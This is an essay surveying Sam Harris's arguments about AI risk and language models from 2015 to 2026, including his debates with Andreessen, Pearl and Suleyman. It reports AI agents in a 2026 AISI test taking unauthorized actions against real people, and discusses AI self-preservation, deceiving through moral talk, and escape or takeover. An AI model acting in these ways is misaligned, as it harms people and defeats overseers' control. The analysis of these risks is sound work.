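# Sam Harris on ChatGPT and large language models, 2022 to 2026

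## What Harris argued before ChatGPT

Sam Harris (born 1967) is an American philosopher, neuroscientist and author who became known in the 2000s as a critic of religion. He has a philosophy degree from Stanford and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from UCLA. Since 2013 he has hosted the podcast Making Sense, which regularly covers artificial intelligence (AI). Since the mid-2010s he has warned that people may build machines more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. He doesn't claim technical expertise. In episode 469 of Making Sense, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (April 2026), he told the technology ethicist Tristan Harris (no relation) that on AI he is "just a consumer of the news", though the danger had seemed obvious to him for at least ten years. He has made most of his comments on AI in speech, so their exact wording often depends on transcripts made by third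 parties or machines.

Narrow AI, such as a chess engine, is good at one task or a limited range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do the full range of intellectual work that humans can do, and a superintelligence would far exceed humans at nearly all of it. The alignment problem is how to make a powerful AI system reliably pursue what people want. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Harris developed his argument before either release and without reference to language models.

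### The argument of 2015 and 2016

In a speech titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Harris traced his interest in the subject to a closed conference in Puerto Rico. The speech circulates in an unsigned, undated transcript, so it is weak evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organized the conference, and Elon Musk brought him along. Harris recalled that people outside such meetings spoke of 50 to 100 years before AI did anything very frightening or very interesting, while even those at the conference who wanted to reassure others conceded that five to ten years could bring alarming progress. He then wrote a short essay, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), for Edge, a website that put a yearly question to scientists and writers. The essay contains most of his later argument but gives no date for superintelligence beyond "one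 day".

Harris gave the best-known version of his argument in a talk at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, which has had more than six million views on TED's website. He told the audience that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is coming must find something wrong with one of three assumptions.

Harris began with the assumption that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. In later interviews he called this substrate independence, meaning that intelligence does not depend on the material that carries it, so computers can have it as brains do. As evidence, he noted that narrow AI already outperforms people at particular tasks and that the human brain, which is made of ordinary atoms, already has general intelligence. The brain is the better evidence because it proves that matter can be generally intelligent.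 It does not quite prove that a digital computer can be, and in the Edge essay Harris had written only that there is no reason to believe otherwise. He left open whether such a machine would be conscious, and thought it could be dangerous either way.

Harris's next assumption was that people will keep improving their machines. He argued that intelligence is so valuable, for curing Alzheimer's disease or understanding the economy, that they will do so if they can. He pictured humanity in front of two doors, one leading to a permanent end to progress in computing and the other to continued progress until machines are smarter than their makers. He thought it would take something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid to stop progress for good. He said the rate of progress does not matter, because any progress at all is enough.

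Taken literally, that last step is wrong. If each year's gain were half the previous year's, progress would never stop, but the total would never reach twice the first year's gain, and machines could improve forever without matching a human. Harris has to assume that gains do not shrink like this. AI research since 2016 shows little sign of such a plateau, so the gap in his argument is mostly a logical one. He also gave little weight to the possibility of governments deliberately halting the work, and compared AI progress to a train that had left the station and had no brake.

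The remaining assumption is that humans are not near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Harris drew a line from a chicken to the mathematician John von Neumann, often named as the cleverest person who ever lived, and thought it overwhelmingly likely that the line extends much further. Machines that surpass human intelligence could then improve themselves, in what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

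These assumptions lead to superintelligence, but Harris needs a further claim about goals to argue that people would lose control of it. He made that claim in 2016 with a comparison to ants. People don't hate ants and sometimes step around them, but they will destroy a colony without a qualm to put up a building. Harris argued that a machine far more competent than its makers could likewise destroy them without malice if its goals differed even slightly from theirs. In the Edge essay he had also raised the possibility that an AGI would try to secure its own survival or more computing power. Researchers call these instrumental goals, meaning goals that a system adopts because they help it achieve some other goal.

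By 2021 Harris was listing the danger as a separate assumption. In *Sam Harris*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he told Fridman, a computer scientist, that there must be ways to build superhuman machines that are incompatible with a happy coexistence, and probably more bad ways than good ones. This claim rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Harris used the same reasoning in 2023 in *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, an episode of Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary Of A CEO. He called it quite a gamble to expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to become wise and kind as well, given how many possible minds there are.

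The argument is weakest where it moves from counting possible designs to predicting the real one, because engineers do not choose a design at random. Fridman raised this objection in 2021. He argued that to gain responsibility, AI systems will have to work alongside people and persuade them at each stage that the systems are safe, which should filter out the worst designs. Harris answered that some of the cleverest people are reckless, and recalled that physicists went ahead with the first nuclear test while some colleagues were still checking the calculations. In 2015 he had made a similar point by imagining ten young men drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to flip a switch. Both points concern whether people would filter out the worst designs, and neither establishes that most of the remaining designs would be dangerous.

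In the TED talk, Harris also warned of dangers that would remain even if the first design behaved exactly as intended. He said it would end most human labor, including intellectual work, and under present political arrangements a few people might become trillionaires while others starved. A rival state that heard of the breakthrough might panic, because the winner would take everything. The only solutions he offered were more thought and something like a Manhattan Project to avoid an arms race and build the technology safely.

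### A million times faster

Harris has used one illustration, with small changes, from 2015 to 2026. He imagines a machine no cleverer than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so, he reasons, the machine would think a million times faster than the team. In one week it would do a million weeks of work, or about 19,200 years, which Harris rounds to 20,000. He used the same factor in 2016 when he said that a six-month lead amounts to a lead of 500,000 years.

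In the Bartlett interview, Harris imagined ten smart people working at this speed and reporting back every two weeks, and said they would make 20,000 years of progress between reports. The figure should be about 38,000; he seems to have doubled the interval but kept the number for one week. The error understates his case, so it doesn't weaken his argument. In 2026, on Making Sense, he reversed the example and asked Tristan Harris to imagine a conversation in which one speaker has two weeks to prepare each sentence. Two weeks are 1,209,600 seconds, and a millionth of that is 1.2 seconds, about as long as a person might pause before replying.

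The example can replace the assumption about the summit. Even if no mind could be better in kind than a good human researcher, a fast enough copy of one would still far outpace everyone else. There are two reasons to doubt the number. The first is that a machine may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion, so faster circuits may not make its thinking faster to the same degree. This weakens the argument less than one might expect, since a machine that thought only a thousand times faster than a person would still do 19 years of thinking in a week. The second reason is harder to answer. Much research depends on events that faster thinking can't speed up, such as the recovery of patients in a clinical trial.

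### Fifty years

Harris deliberately left dates out of his assumptions. The most common reassurance he heard from AI researchers was that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years away. One had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the TED talk, Harris called any appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur". He argued that if the assumptions hold, superintelligence will arrive eventually, and nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely. He also didn't think 50 years was long, and showed the audience 50 years laid out in months. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argued that people would not be at ease if an alien civilization sent word that it would arrive on Earth in 50 years.

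He is right that a distant date does not remove the problem, but the date still affects how much anyone should worry now. Urgency depends on whether someone could build a superintelligence before there has been enough time to make it safe. Not knowing how long the safety work will take is a reason to start early, and it also makes any news about when superintelligence might arrive useful. Harris has nevertheless kept using the phrase, and in 2026 he applied it to Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who became alarmed when progress sped up.

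Harris argued that people were calm about the danger of AI because they found it fun to think about. He opened the TED talk by predicting that most listeners would find the prospect of destruction by AI "kind of cool". Nobody would have enjoyed a talk warning of global famine, he said, but death by science fiction is fun to think about, and he included himself among those who could not summon the right emotion. He said nearly the same in April 2026, using land poisoned by radioactive waste as the example that is no fun at all, and added that new reports of AI systems misbehaving produce laughter as much as anything else. His evidence is introspection and the reaction of audiences, which is thin support for a claim about people in general, though it is consistent with his own decade of interest in the subject.

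### What he expected by November 2022

Harris took a steady interest in AI in these years, but he did not rank it as the greatest danger. In February 2018 he discussed arms races and the possibility of deceptive machines with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in Making Sense's *AI* (2018). The following spring he spent nearly four hours on the history and prospects of the field with Russell, the historian George Dyson and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, in an episode announced in Edge's *Possible Minds* (2019). When Lucas Perry asked him about the world's most important problems, in the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most* (2020), Harris named people's failure to agree on basic facts. He thought a catastrophe that left its survivors in lasting misery was more likely than extinction, and he ranked accidental nuclear war high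 among the possible causes. When Fridman asked him a year later about the biggest threat to human survival, Harris similarly answered that people cannot agree on what the threats are.

The conversation with Fridman is also the clearest guide to what Harris expected of neural networks shortly before ChatGPT. He reasoned from the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. As Harris remembered it, about four hours of practice were enough for it to beat every human and every earlier chess program. He supposed that machines would surpass people just as quickly in each of the hundred or so most prized human abilities, and he named facial recognition, the detection of emotion and natural language processing as candidates. He thought "human-level" AI would be a mirage, because a machine that reached the human standard in some skill would pass it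 at once, as pocket calculators had. Fridman thought the change would take decades. Harris doubted that, arguing that even mathematically minded people misjudge exponential growth, but he offered no estimate of his own and said only "who knows when" anyone could build such systems.

So he included language on his list but didn't single it out. He also had a different route in mind from the one that led to ChatGPT. AlphaZero mastered board games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner, without learning from human games. A language model starts with an enormous amount of human writing and learns many skills together, most of which have no clear measure of success. The three assumptions don't favor either route.

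On 22 November 2022, eight days before the release of ChatGPT, Making Sense (2022) released a documentary on AI from the series *The Essential Sam Harris*. The filmmaker Jay Shapiro assembled it from old episodes, so it shows the state of the podcast's discussion at that point and contains no new forecast from Harris. Yudkowsky, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark describe the dangers, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, talks about terrorism and weapons. Gopnik doubts that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is leading toward superintelligence at all. Finally, the physicist David Deutsch argues that many fears about alignment rest on a misunderstanding of how knowledge grows.

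## Whether language models are intelligent

Harris's argument didn't depend on how a superintelligence would be built, so ChatGPT neither confirmed nor refuted it. But ChatGPT did raise the question of whether language models were an early form of the machine he had been warning about. He discussed this in *The Trouble with AI*, episode 312 of his podcast Making Sense, released on 7 March 2023. His guests were Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who worries about superintelligence, and Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur known for criticizing current AI methods. Both guests doubted that deep learning alone would lead to AGI.

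### What deep learning could not do in 2023

One of the guests' examples was a model that had seen many multiplication problems but failed at four-digit ones, according to Summify's *The Trouble with AI*, a machine-made summary of the episode. A child who understands long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, so the model had apparently learned something other than the rule. The guests partly blamed the way a neural network stores what it learns. A network is in effect a large circuit, which is a clumsy way to express a rule that takes only a few lines of code.

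Russell's other example came from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Programs far stronger than any grandmaster had lost to humans who exploited gaps in the programs' grasp of basic concepts. Russell and Marcus saw the same brittleness in driverless cars and in image recognition, where a small change to a picture can make a program misidentify it.

The multiplication failure is out of date. Leading models now write out intermediate steps or run a short program, so they no longer have to produce the answer in a single pass through the network, and they do mathematics at research level. But models still invent facts, as one system discussed in the episode did when it reported that Elon Musk had died, and they still sometimes fail at things people find easy.

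Harris counted himself among the worried in that conversation. When Marcus suggested that more interpretable systems would help, Russell answered that even a reliable and highly competent system would be hard to control. A week later, Harris gave his own assessment in an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast published on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 came out the same day, so he was judging earlier models. ChatGPT had impressed him, but he thought current deep learning techniques might not be enough for AGI. He was still concerned about AGI because he expected the money at stake to keep research going until people had built something like aliens of their own design.

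### Can a machine that isn't alive have goals?

Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought the fear of AI was entirely mistaken. In June 2023 he published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, and then defended it in an interview with a colleague, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). Harris read from the essay in his conversation with Andreessen on Making Sense, *Debating the Future of AI* (2023), episode 324, published on 28 June. The conversation lasts two hours, and less than half of it is outside the paywall.

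Andreessen argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is code that people write, own and use. In his view, people who fear that AI will decide to kill people are mistaking it for a living thing.

Harris replied that the danger doesn't require any wish to kill. He returned to his 2016 comparison with ants, this time speaking of the insects that die when people build a house. The comparison answers only part of Andreessen's argument, because the builders are alive and want a house. Andreessen could accept that indifference is deadly and still deny that a machine would ever want anything.

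Harris's appeal to instrumental goals answers this objection. A chess program isn't alive and presumably desires nothing, yet it picks moves that lead to checkmate and blocks its opponent's attempts to prevent it. This is enough for a machine to have a goal in the sense that matters for safety. Russell had explained in March that a system with even a simple objective can come to protect its own existence without being programmed to, because it can't finish the task if someone switches it off. Andreessen is right that an AI lacks the drives evolution gave to animals, which removes one source of dangerous goals, but people give machines objectives all the time.

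Harris also answered him with an argument from evolution. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but they now spend much of their lives on other things. In the interview with Steven Bartlett on The Diary Of A CEO that summer, he said that a man who lived by evolution's program would find donating to sperm banks the best possible use of his time. Nothing in that program concerns democracy or curing diseases, and some people choose to have no children. He concluded that people have no reason to expect a machine to keep its makers' values just because they wrote its first code, particularly if it can rewrite that code.

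The comparison is weak because engineers can test a model, find out what it does and train it again, while evolution has no foresight and can't inspect what it has produced. But developers train a neural network by rewarding some results and penalizing others, not by writing its behavior line by line, and what it learns may differ from what they intended. In that respect training resembles natural selection more than ordinary programming, so the comparison supports a worry about unintended goals, though it can't show how common they would be.

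Harris also asked Bartlett to imagine that dogs had invented human beings to improve their lives. The invention would have gone well for about 10,000 years, since people feed dogs, take them to the vet and make irrational sacrifices for them. Then a virus that kills 90 percent of the people it infects starts jumping from dogs to humans. People might well kill every dog, and the dogs would never know why. This is a better illustration than the insects because the weaker party is in danger even though the stronger one is fond of it, not indifferent to it.

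Harris also returned to Russell's aliens, who announce that they are on their way. In the TED talk he had used them to argue that a distant date is no reason for comfort. With Andreessen and Bartlett he used them to argue that people would be entering a relationship with something more intelligent than themselves. Andreessen would reject the premise of the comparison, since aliens are alive and arrive with their own purposes. The comparison conveys how Harris thinks people should feel if he is right about goals, but it doesn't support his claim about goals.

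Harris told Bartlett that whether an AI system is conscious is a separate problem from its intelligence, and one that also deserves attention. A superhuman system, he said, could be completely unconscious and still solve problems and improve itself in ways that nobody understood. Consciousness does matter to him in other settings. He would gladly take a cure for cancer from an insentient machine. But when someone sent him what looked like an AI-generated conversation between Alan Watts and Terence McKenna, two writers he loves, he didn't listen, because only a real conversation between them would have interested him.

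Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also came up in the debate, though Andreessen stated it imprecisely. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. It doesn't imply that intelligent machines will probably have bad goals, or anything about whether they would be conscious. Harris needs it only to reject the idea that a machine clever enough to destroy humanity would necessarily be too wise to do so.

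### GPT-4's moral reasoning

Andreessen thought that language models had already given people reason to reject the fear that a powerful machine would pursue a foolish goal without noticing the harm. In his view, GPT-4 can discuss ethics and reasons well about moral questions, so anyone with this fear now has to explain why a machine that can talk sensibly about harm would behave like that. He still held this position three years later, when he told the podcast host Michael Malice in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026) that large language models differ from earlier visions of AI.

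He has a point against one older fear, which was reasonable before language models: that a machine told to cure cancer might take the instruction literally and do something monstrous because it couldn't tell what people meant. GPT-4 usually interpreted instructions as people meant them, so anyone who still expects a disaster has to explain it by what the machine is disposed to do.

One of Harris's two answers was that GPT-4 was not yet superintelligent, so its good behavior showed little about a system that was. This is fair, but by the same reasoning, bad behavior by today's models is also weaker evidence about superintelligence than Harris might like.

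His other answer was that intelligence includes the ability to lie. A system that can work out the right thing to say may say it for many reasons, so a good answer about ethics doesn't show that the system will act on it. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes. AISI had disabled some safety filters for the test, so the agents' behavior is weak evidence about ordinary use. But Andreessen's argument requires moral reasoning itself to govern conduct, and whatever these agents could have said about ethics, it didn't stop them from acting without authorization.

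Andreessen also argued that clever people don't run society, so there is no reason to think that a cleverer machine would. This objection has nothing to do with language models. Many brilliant people do work for less brilliant ones. Power also depends on money, allies and legal authority, and a machine might have none of these.

Harris's answer is that he has a much larger gap in mind. With Bartlett he spoke of the danger to "the dumber species" in the presence of a smarter one, and cited what people have done to other animals as evidence. The cleverest person in a company is only slightly cleverer than the boss and also needs food, sleep and a salary. Chimpanzees are much less intelligent than humans and do not direct human work. The comparison between species is the right one if a machine gets that far ahead of people, but Andreessen's observation about office life may be a better guide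 to a machine that is only somewhat more capable.

### Never merely human

Some of this dispute is about what intelligence means. Speaking to Bartlett, Harris loosely defined it as the ability to solve problems, meet goals and make decisions in response to data and a changing environment. General intelligence can do this across the range of situations people encounter, and getting better at one task doesn't make it worse at another. His example was that getting better at recognizing a cup doesn't make him lose the ability to tell whether someone has just spoken. Chess engines lacked this generality and couldn't even play tic-tac-toe.

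By this definition, a language model is intelligent to the extent that it solves problems, whatever goes on inside it. The lack of understanding that Marcus complained of counts against it only where it leads to failure. Harris can also use the definition to answer Andreessen easily, perhaps too easily. If intelligence is the ability to meet goals, it includes the ability to win allies and get promoted, and a professor who wants power and can't get it is to that extent less intelligent. That makes "More intelligent things get their way" close to true by definition, but leaves open whether machines will acquire that kind of intelligence.

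Harris didn't apply his definition consistently to the models of the time. In the same interview he mentioned GPT-4 as an example of narrow AI whose near-term misuse worried him. But GPT-4 could write essays, translate and answer medical questions. He also reported, citing others, that language models were writing better code than people about half the time. By his own test GPT-4 was much more general than a chess engine but well short of AGI, so it fit neither of his two categories well.

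Harris also claimed that AGI will never be merely human-level, "even for 15 minutes". He had called human-level AI a mirage in 2021, and he now explained why more fully. He argued that each narrow system is already superhuman at its own task, as a phone is at arithmetic. Machines also have perfect memories, can copy themselves and can share what one learns with every copy. To build a human-level AGI, engineers would have to weaken these abilities on purpose, and nobody has a reason to do that.

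The premise is too strong. Many narrow systems are worse than people at their tasks, and the Go programs that Russell had described to Harris a few months earlier were superhuman in ordinary play but could be beaten by a trick. A weaker premise still supports most of the conclusion. If AGI means matching people at every kind of intellectual work, the first AGI would be superhuman in most respects, because abilities improve at different speeds and the others would already have passed the human level by the time the slowest reached it.

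This doesn't support the idea that the change would be sudden. If abilities pass the human level one at a time, people live for years with systems that are far better than they are at some things and worse at others, as they do now. Models that can do advanced mathematics still misread pictures that most people would understand easily.

This kind of unevenness limits what a system can do alone, because a person has to check the steps where it is unreliable. Harris partly allowed for it when he said that the first AGI might lack something and still be "functionally general", meaning good enough at everything people care about. With that allowance, his claim is plausible, but it no longer identifies a moment when superhuman AGI arrives.

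### Judea Pearl's objection

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA and a pioneer of causal reasoning in AI, thinks that language models won't reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Harris interviewed him on episode 453 of *Making Sense*, "AI and the New Face of Antisemitism", published on 16 January 2026. Pearl called the models tremendously impressive but said they had diverted the field from AGI, which needed fundamental breakthroughs. When Harris asked whether more data and computing power would be enough, Pearl said no, because some of the limits are mathematical.

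Pearl's argument uses what he calls the ladder of causation. Summify's *The Limits of AI Understanding* lists its three rungs as association, intervention and counterfactuals, or seeing, doing and imagining. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a certain drug died more often than patients who didn't. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it mainly to the sickest patients. In Pearl's notation, the records give P(death | drug), the probability of death among patients who took the drug. A doctor wants P(death | do(drug)), the probability of death if doctors give the drug to patients regardless of how sick they are. More records of the same kind would make the estimate of the first probability more precise but wouldn't determine the second.

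An experiment can measure the second quantity but not what would have happened to a particular patient. Suppose half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. Pearl's own example of a question on this top rung was what would have happened between David and Goliath if the wind had been different.

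Harris asked whether developers could give the models the raw hospital data. Pearl answered that the ladder of causation was the obstacle. He said that today's models take in interpretations written by physicians who already have a theory of the disease, rather than discovering the theory from the data. The models then produce "some sort of mysterious summary" of what people have written.

The mathematics is sound, but it limits what anyone can infer from a given kind of data, and language models learn from more than one kind. Their training text includes the results of experiments and a vast number of causal explanations, so they get much of their causal knowledge secondhand, as most people do. Models that work as agents can also change something, such as a line of code, and observe the effect, which puts them on the second rung. Language models have since found new results in mathematics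 too, which is more than summarizing but doesn't require inferring causes from data. Pearl may still be right that they are poor at discovering causes for themselves, but the ladder alone can't settle that, so it has to be tested by experiment.

Harris didn't contest Pearl's case. He asked whether other pioneers of the field disagreed, and Pearl said they mostly didn't address it. Harris then asked whether Pearl worried, in principle, about an AGI built in some other way that could improve itself and escape control. Pearl said "absolutely" and saw no computational obstacle to such a system. He also dismissed the percentages that people in the industry attach to the risk, since nobody has a technical means of calculating them.

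Pearl, the guest with the lowest opinion of language models, mostly agreed with Harris about the danger. Harris described a proposal by Russell to build a machine that stays permanently uncertain about what people want and keeps trying to find out. Pearl called it a nice frame but saw nothing to stop the machine from getting around it. Harris then wondered why some people near the field, perhaps including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, believe that a machine could never form goals its makers hadn't anticipated. In reply, Pearl compared the machine to a baby in a crib, who learns by playing why one toy makes a noise and another doesn't. He said any intelligent system has to explore its environment this way, and that people are part of that environment.

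Harris said this seemed obvious to him. The argument answers Andreessen more directly than the example of the insects did, because it describes how a machine could acquire new aims without being alive. But Pearl argued only that nothing in theory rules this out, and designers might be able to restrict what a system explores, for instance by letting it learn in a simulation. Pearl's doubts about language models are relevant to when AGI might arrive, but in the free part of the episode Harris never asked him how long the missing breakthroughs would take.

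## Public release, misinformation and regulation

The release of language models changed two of Harris's views. He had thought that AI companies would become more cautious as their systems improved, and that AGI itself was the danger worth worrying about. He explained both changes to Steven Bartlett in the interview on The Diary Of A CEO. A radio station's listing, The Diary Of CEO's *WARNING By Sam Harris* (2023), dates the episode to 7 August 2023. They probably recorded it in July, because Bartlett says Meta had announced its social network Threads a couple of weeks before.

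### Release without a decision

For about ten years, Harris and the AI safety researchers he talked to had pictured a powerful system kept on computers with no internet connection, which engineers call an air gap. In this scenario, a company such as Google or Facebook would one day have something impressive, and its staff would have to decide whether to give it access to the stock market or people's medical data. Harris expected even the doubters to be worried by then, and thought someone might call China to suggest that both sides slow down.

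Harris told The Diary Of A CEO that by the summer of 2023 the moment had passed without anyone facing the choice. Companies had already connected language models to the internet, millions of people were using them, and other firms were building businesses on them. He found this "genuinely surprising" and attributed it to incentives. He didn't think Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Russell had ever assumed this would happen, though he said he would have to check the old conversations.

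Harris's earlier expectation had some basis. In Making Sense's *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?* (28 August 2023), his guest was Mustafa Suleyman, who had cofounded the AI company DeepMind and was by then running Inflection AI. Suleyman recalled that DeepMind's 2010 business plan had promised to build AGI safely and ethically. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made it a condition that an ethics and safety board with some independent members would oversee the technology, and that nobody would use it for military purposes or state surveillance. But OpenAI, not DeepMind, released ChatGPT. Harris's expectation required all the leading companies to be careful, because caution at one company does little good if a competitor goes first.

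The companies did not quite skip the decision he had imagined, because nobody thought the first chatbots were superintelligent. A developer could still keep a more dangerous model offline, but that would mean giving up an established way of working. The agents' unauthorized actions in AISI's test of July 2026 are an example of the harm an air gap is meant to prevent.

Harris also thinks that AI will be hard to switch off if it works well, because hospitals, airplanes and missile systems will all depend on it before truly general AI arrives. By then, he says, "There's nothing to turn off". When he had made this argument to Marc Andreessen in June, Andreessen answered that people could turn off the internet. Harris could hardly believe he was serious. He told Bartlett that North Korea can do that, which is why North Korea is the way it is, and that anywhere else the economic cost alone would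 be unimaginable.

Andreessen is right that people could shut down the internet to stop an AI system, but, as Harris says, they almost certainly wouldn't. Most real cases would call for something less drastic. A hospital can replace one model with another, and a company can withdraw a faulty model while leaving the internet on. People who depend on AI would find it hard to give up altogether, but they might still be able to remove a particular system. Harris has a better case if the system resists removal, because shutting down one data center would not remove copies running elsewhere.

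### Fake articles and fake films

Bartlett assumed that superintelligence was the problem that concerned Harris most. Harris replied that life could become "unlivable" before anyone built it, because of what people would do with narrow AI. He said he had once been concerned only about AGI, but that Donald Trump's presidency and the COVID pandemic had changed this. The fear was older than he suggested. In 2020 and 2021 he had already called people's inability to agree on facts the most important problem, and in 2023 he added that AI would make it much worse.

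Harris gave timeframes for misinformation, which he had avoided doing for superintelligence. He thought most of what passed for information online could be fake within one or two years. "All the friction for misinformation has been taken out of the system," he said. He suggested that a teenager might ask GPT-5 for a thousand journal articles claiming that mRNA vaccines cause cancer, each with 150 citations and in the style of *Nature* or *The Lancet*, and have them in five minutes. He also thought that in perhaps 18 months or three years, but not 30, someone could ask for a 45-minute documentary denying the Holocaust, with archival images and Hitler speaking German, and then ask for 10,000 more.

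Harris was roughly right about what the tools would be able to do. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two years after the interview, and language models can now easily write a plausible imitation of a scientific paper. A commercial chatbot may refuse the request about vaccines, but anyone with enough computing power can run a downloadable model that has no such restriction. Video generators can now also produce realistic clips with speech. The 45-minute documentary was a more demanding example than his argument required, because a hoax rarely needs to be that long.

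The forecast that most information online would be fake is much harder to judge, because it conflates machine-written text with false text. A chatbot's summary of the causes of the Second World War may be accurate, and Harris told Bartlett he was happy to use one. Even an exact count of machine-written pages would therefore not show whether he was right.

Harris said that holding an election most of the population accepted as valid was already close to impossible in the United States, and that language models and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) would make it harder. Later in the conversation, he appears to have said that a 2024 election most Americans recognized as valid would be "an amazing victory", whoever won. The transcript attributes this remark to Bartlett, but the speaker labels appear to have been swapped, since the remark continues Harris's argument and Bartlett's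 question about it is labeled as Harris's.

During that campaign, in January 2024, automated calls using an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. But the breakdown Sam Harris feared did not follow. Trump won in November, Kamala Harris conceded the next day, and Congress certified the result in January 2025 without violence. This is a weak test of Sam Harris's forecast, because Trump, who had refused to accept defeat in 2020, had no reason to dispute a count he had won. The accepted result also does not show how much AI-made material voters saw, or whether it changed any votes.

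Fakes that are cheap to produce also may not deceive many people, because people have limited time to read them. Harris would answer that an audience for them already exists. He said the internet is so big that bad information no longer goes away when someone debunks it, and that a person can live in a conspiracy cult for life. Fake studies and films would give such people more support for what they believe. That is plausible, but it suggests that AI would mainly strengthen the beliefs of people who are already convinced, and they may not need better evidence.

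Chatbots may also counter misinformation and extreme views. In July 2026 the psychologist Paul Bloom told Harris, in the Making Sense episode *Artificial Intimacy*, that social media drives people to extremes whereas AI often has a "normalizing function". He had once asked a chatbot whether the Holocaust could have happened in another country, and it sternly reminded him that the Holocaust did happen. This is only one anecdote, but three years earlier Harris had considered only how AI would help people who wanted to spread lies, not what it would tell people who asked it questions.

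### Vouching for what is real

Harris had been asking guests for a remedy because he didn't regard the technical side as his field. In May 2023 he discussed deepfakes and the impossibility of fighting misinformation with the writer David Auerbach in Making Sense's *The Digital Multiverse* (2023). On 6 July he spoke with Nina Schick, who wrote an early book on AI-generated content, in Making Sense's *AI & Information Integrity* (2023). Among other things, they discussed the choice between detecting fakes, which becomes harder as the fakes improve, and authenticating genuine material by attaching a record of its origin.

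Harris described a form of authentication to Bartlett. He expected that people would eventually have to declare "epistemological bankruptcy" and assume that anything especially lurid or agitating was fake until proven otherwise. They would then return to gatekeepers, and might trust a photograph only if it came from Getty Images or from a newspaper, such as *The New York Times*, that had a process for checking it. He also imagined a digital watermark that an ordinary web browser could read, but he didn't know what form the technology would take.

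Harris acknowledged that if a video appeared to show Vladimir Putin announcing a missile launch, the world would have about 30 minutes to find out whether it was real. He said an automated system might lack the common sense of a Soviet officer who had decided that a warning of a few American missiles must be an error, because a real attack would have involved many more. The officer was Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at an early-warning center in 1983. Harris called him a submarine commander, apparently confusing him with Vasily Arkhipov, a naval officer who helped prevent the firing of a nuclear torpedo in 1962.

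Other things he told Bartlett are stronger evidence against his remedy. He thought half of American society had no trust at all in institutions such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those people are unlikely to accept a newspaper's word that a video is real. He also said he had spent 12 years on Twitter, and he blamed it for almost everything bad that had happened to him in the past decade. He had come to believe that the site gave him a misleading picture of other people, but it kept changing his opinion of them. If knowing that a source was misleading did not protect him, a label on a video may not protect others.

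Assuming that lurid material is fake also makes real evidence easier to dismiss. A politician filmed taking a bribe can call the video a deepfake, and a witness who recorded it on a phone has no newspaper's verification process to support it. Authentication reduces this problem only if ordinary cameras and phones can provide it too.

### A pause, a cartel and China

Bartlett asked Harris to imagine a button that would stop the development of AI. Harris said he would definitely pause it until people understood the alignment problem. Bartlett then asked him to imagine a permanent pause, with AI never improving beyond its 2023 level. Harris hesitated because aligned superhuman AI could do so much good, but said he took the risk to human existence seriously enough to pause it anyway. He reasoned that human intelligence is general but slow, and that researchers would eventually cure cancer without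 better machines, though he didn't discuss the many people who would die of it in the meantime. He thought preventing nuclear war or an engineered pandemic requires saner politics rather than superhuman intelligence.

He did not expect anyone to get such a button. He argued that even three percent more intelligence would pay for itself, so there was "no brake to pull". Three weeks later, on Making Sense, he acknowledged that some people were calling for a moratorium, and he compared AI, in conversation with Suleyman, to a rocket that would have to be repaired while it was taking off. He thought some regulation was necessary but didn't know what form it should take.

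Suleyman agreed that the incentives were overwhelming, but he said people had spent far too much time discussing a machine that suddenly improves itself and takes over. He still cared about that risk, but was more worried about the spread of misinformation and how easily people could exercise power. He proposed judging AI by what it could do rather than what it could say, and expected systems that would operate a web browser, make telephone calls and deal with other AIs. He was looking 10 to 20 years ahead, but AI agents were already doing much of this by 2026.

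This was close to Harris's near-term worry. He had told Bartlett that building a nuclear bomb takes a team and scarce materials, whereas AI might let one person do enormous damage, for instance by designing a virus. They differed over priority, but less than it sounds, because an AI that can act on its own is both easier to misuse and harder to control.

Andreessen objected to regulation in his June 2023 essay. He warned that large AI companies were asking for rules that would protect them from start-ups and open-source software and create a government-approved cartel. He also thought the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI while the United States held back, so he wanted American companies, large and small, to build as fast as they could.

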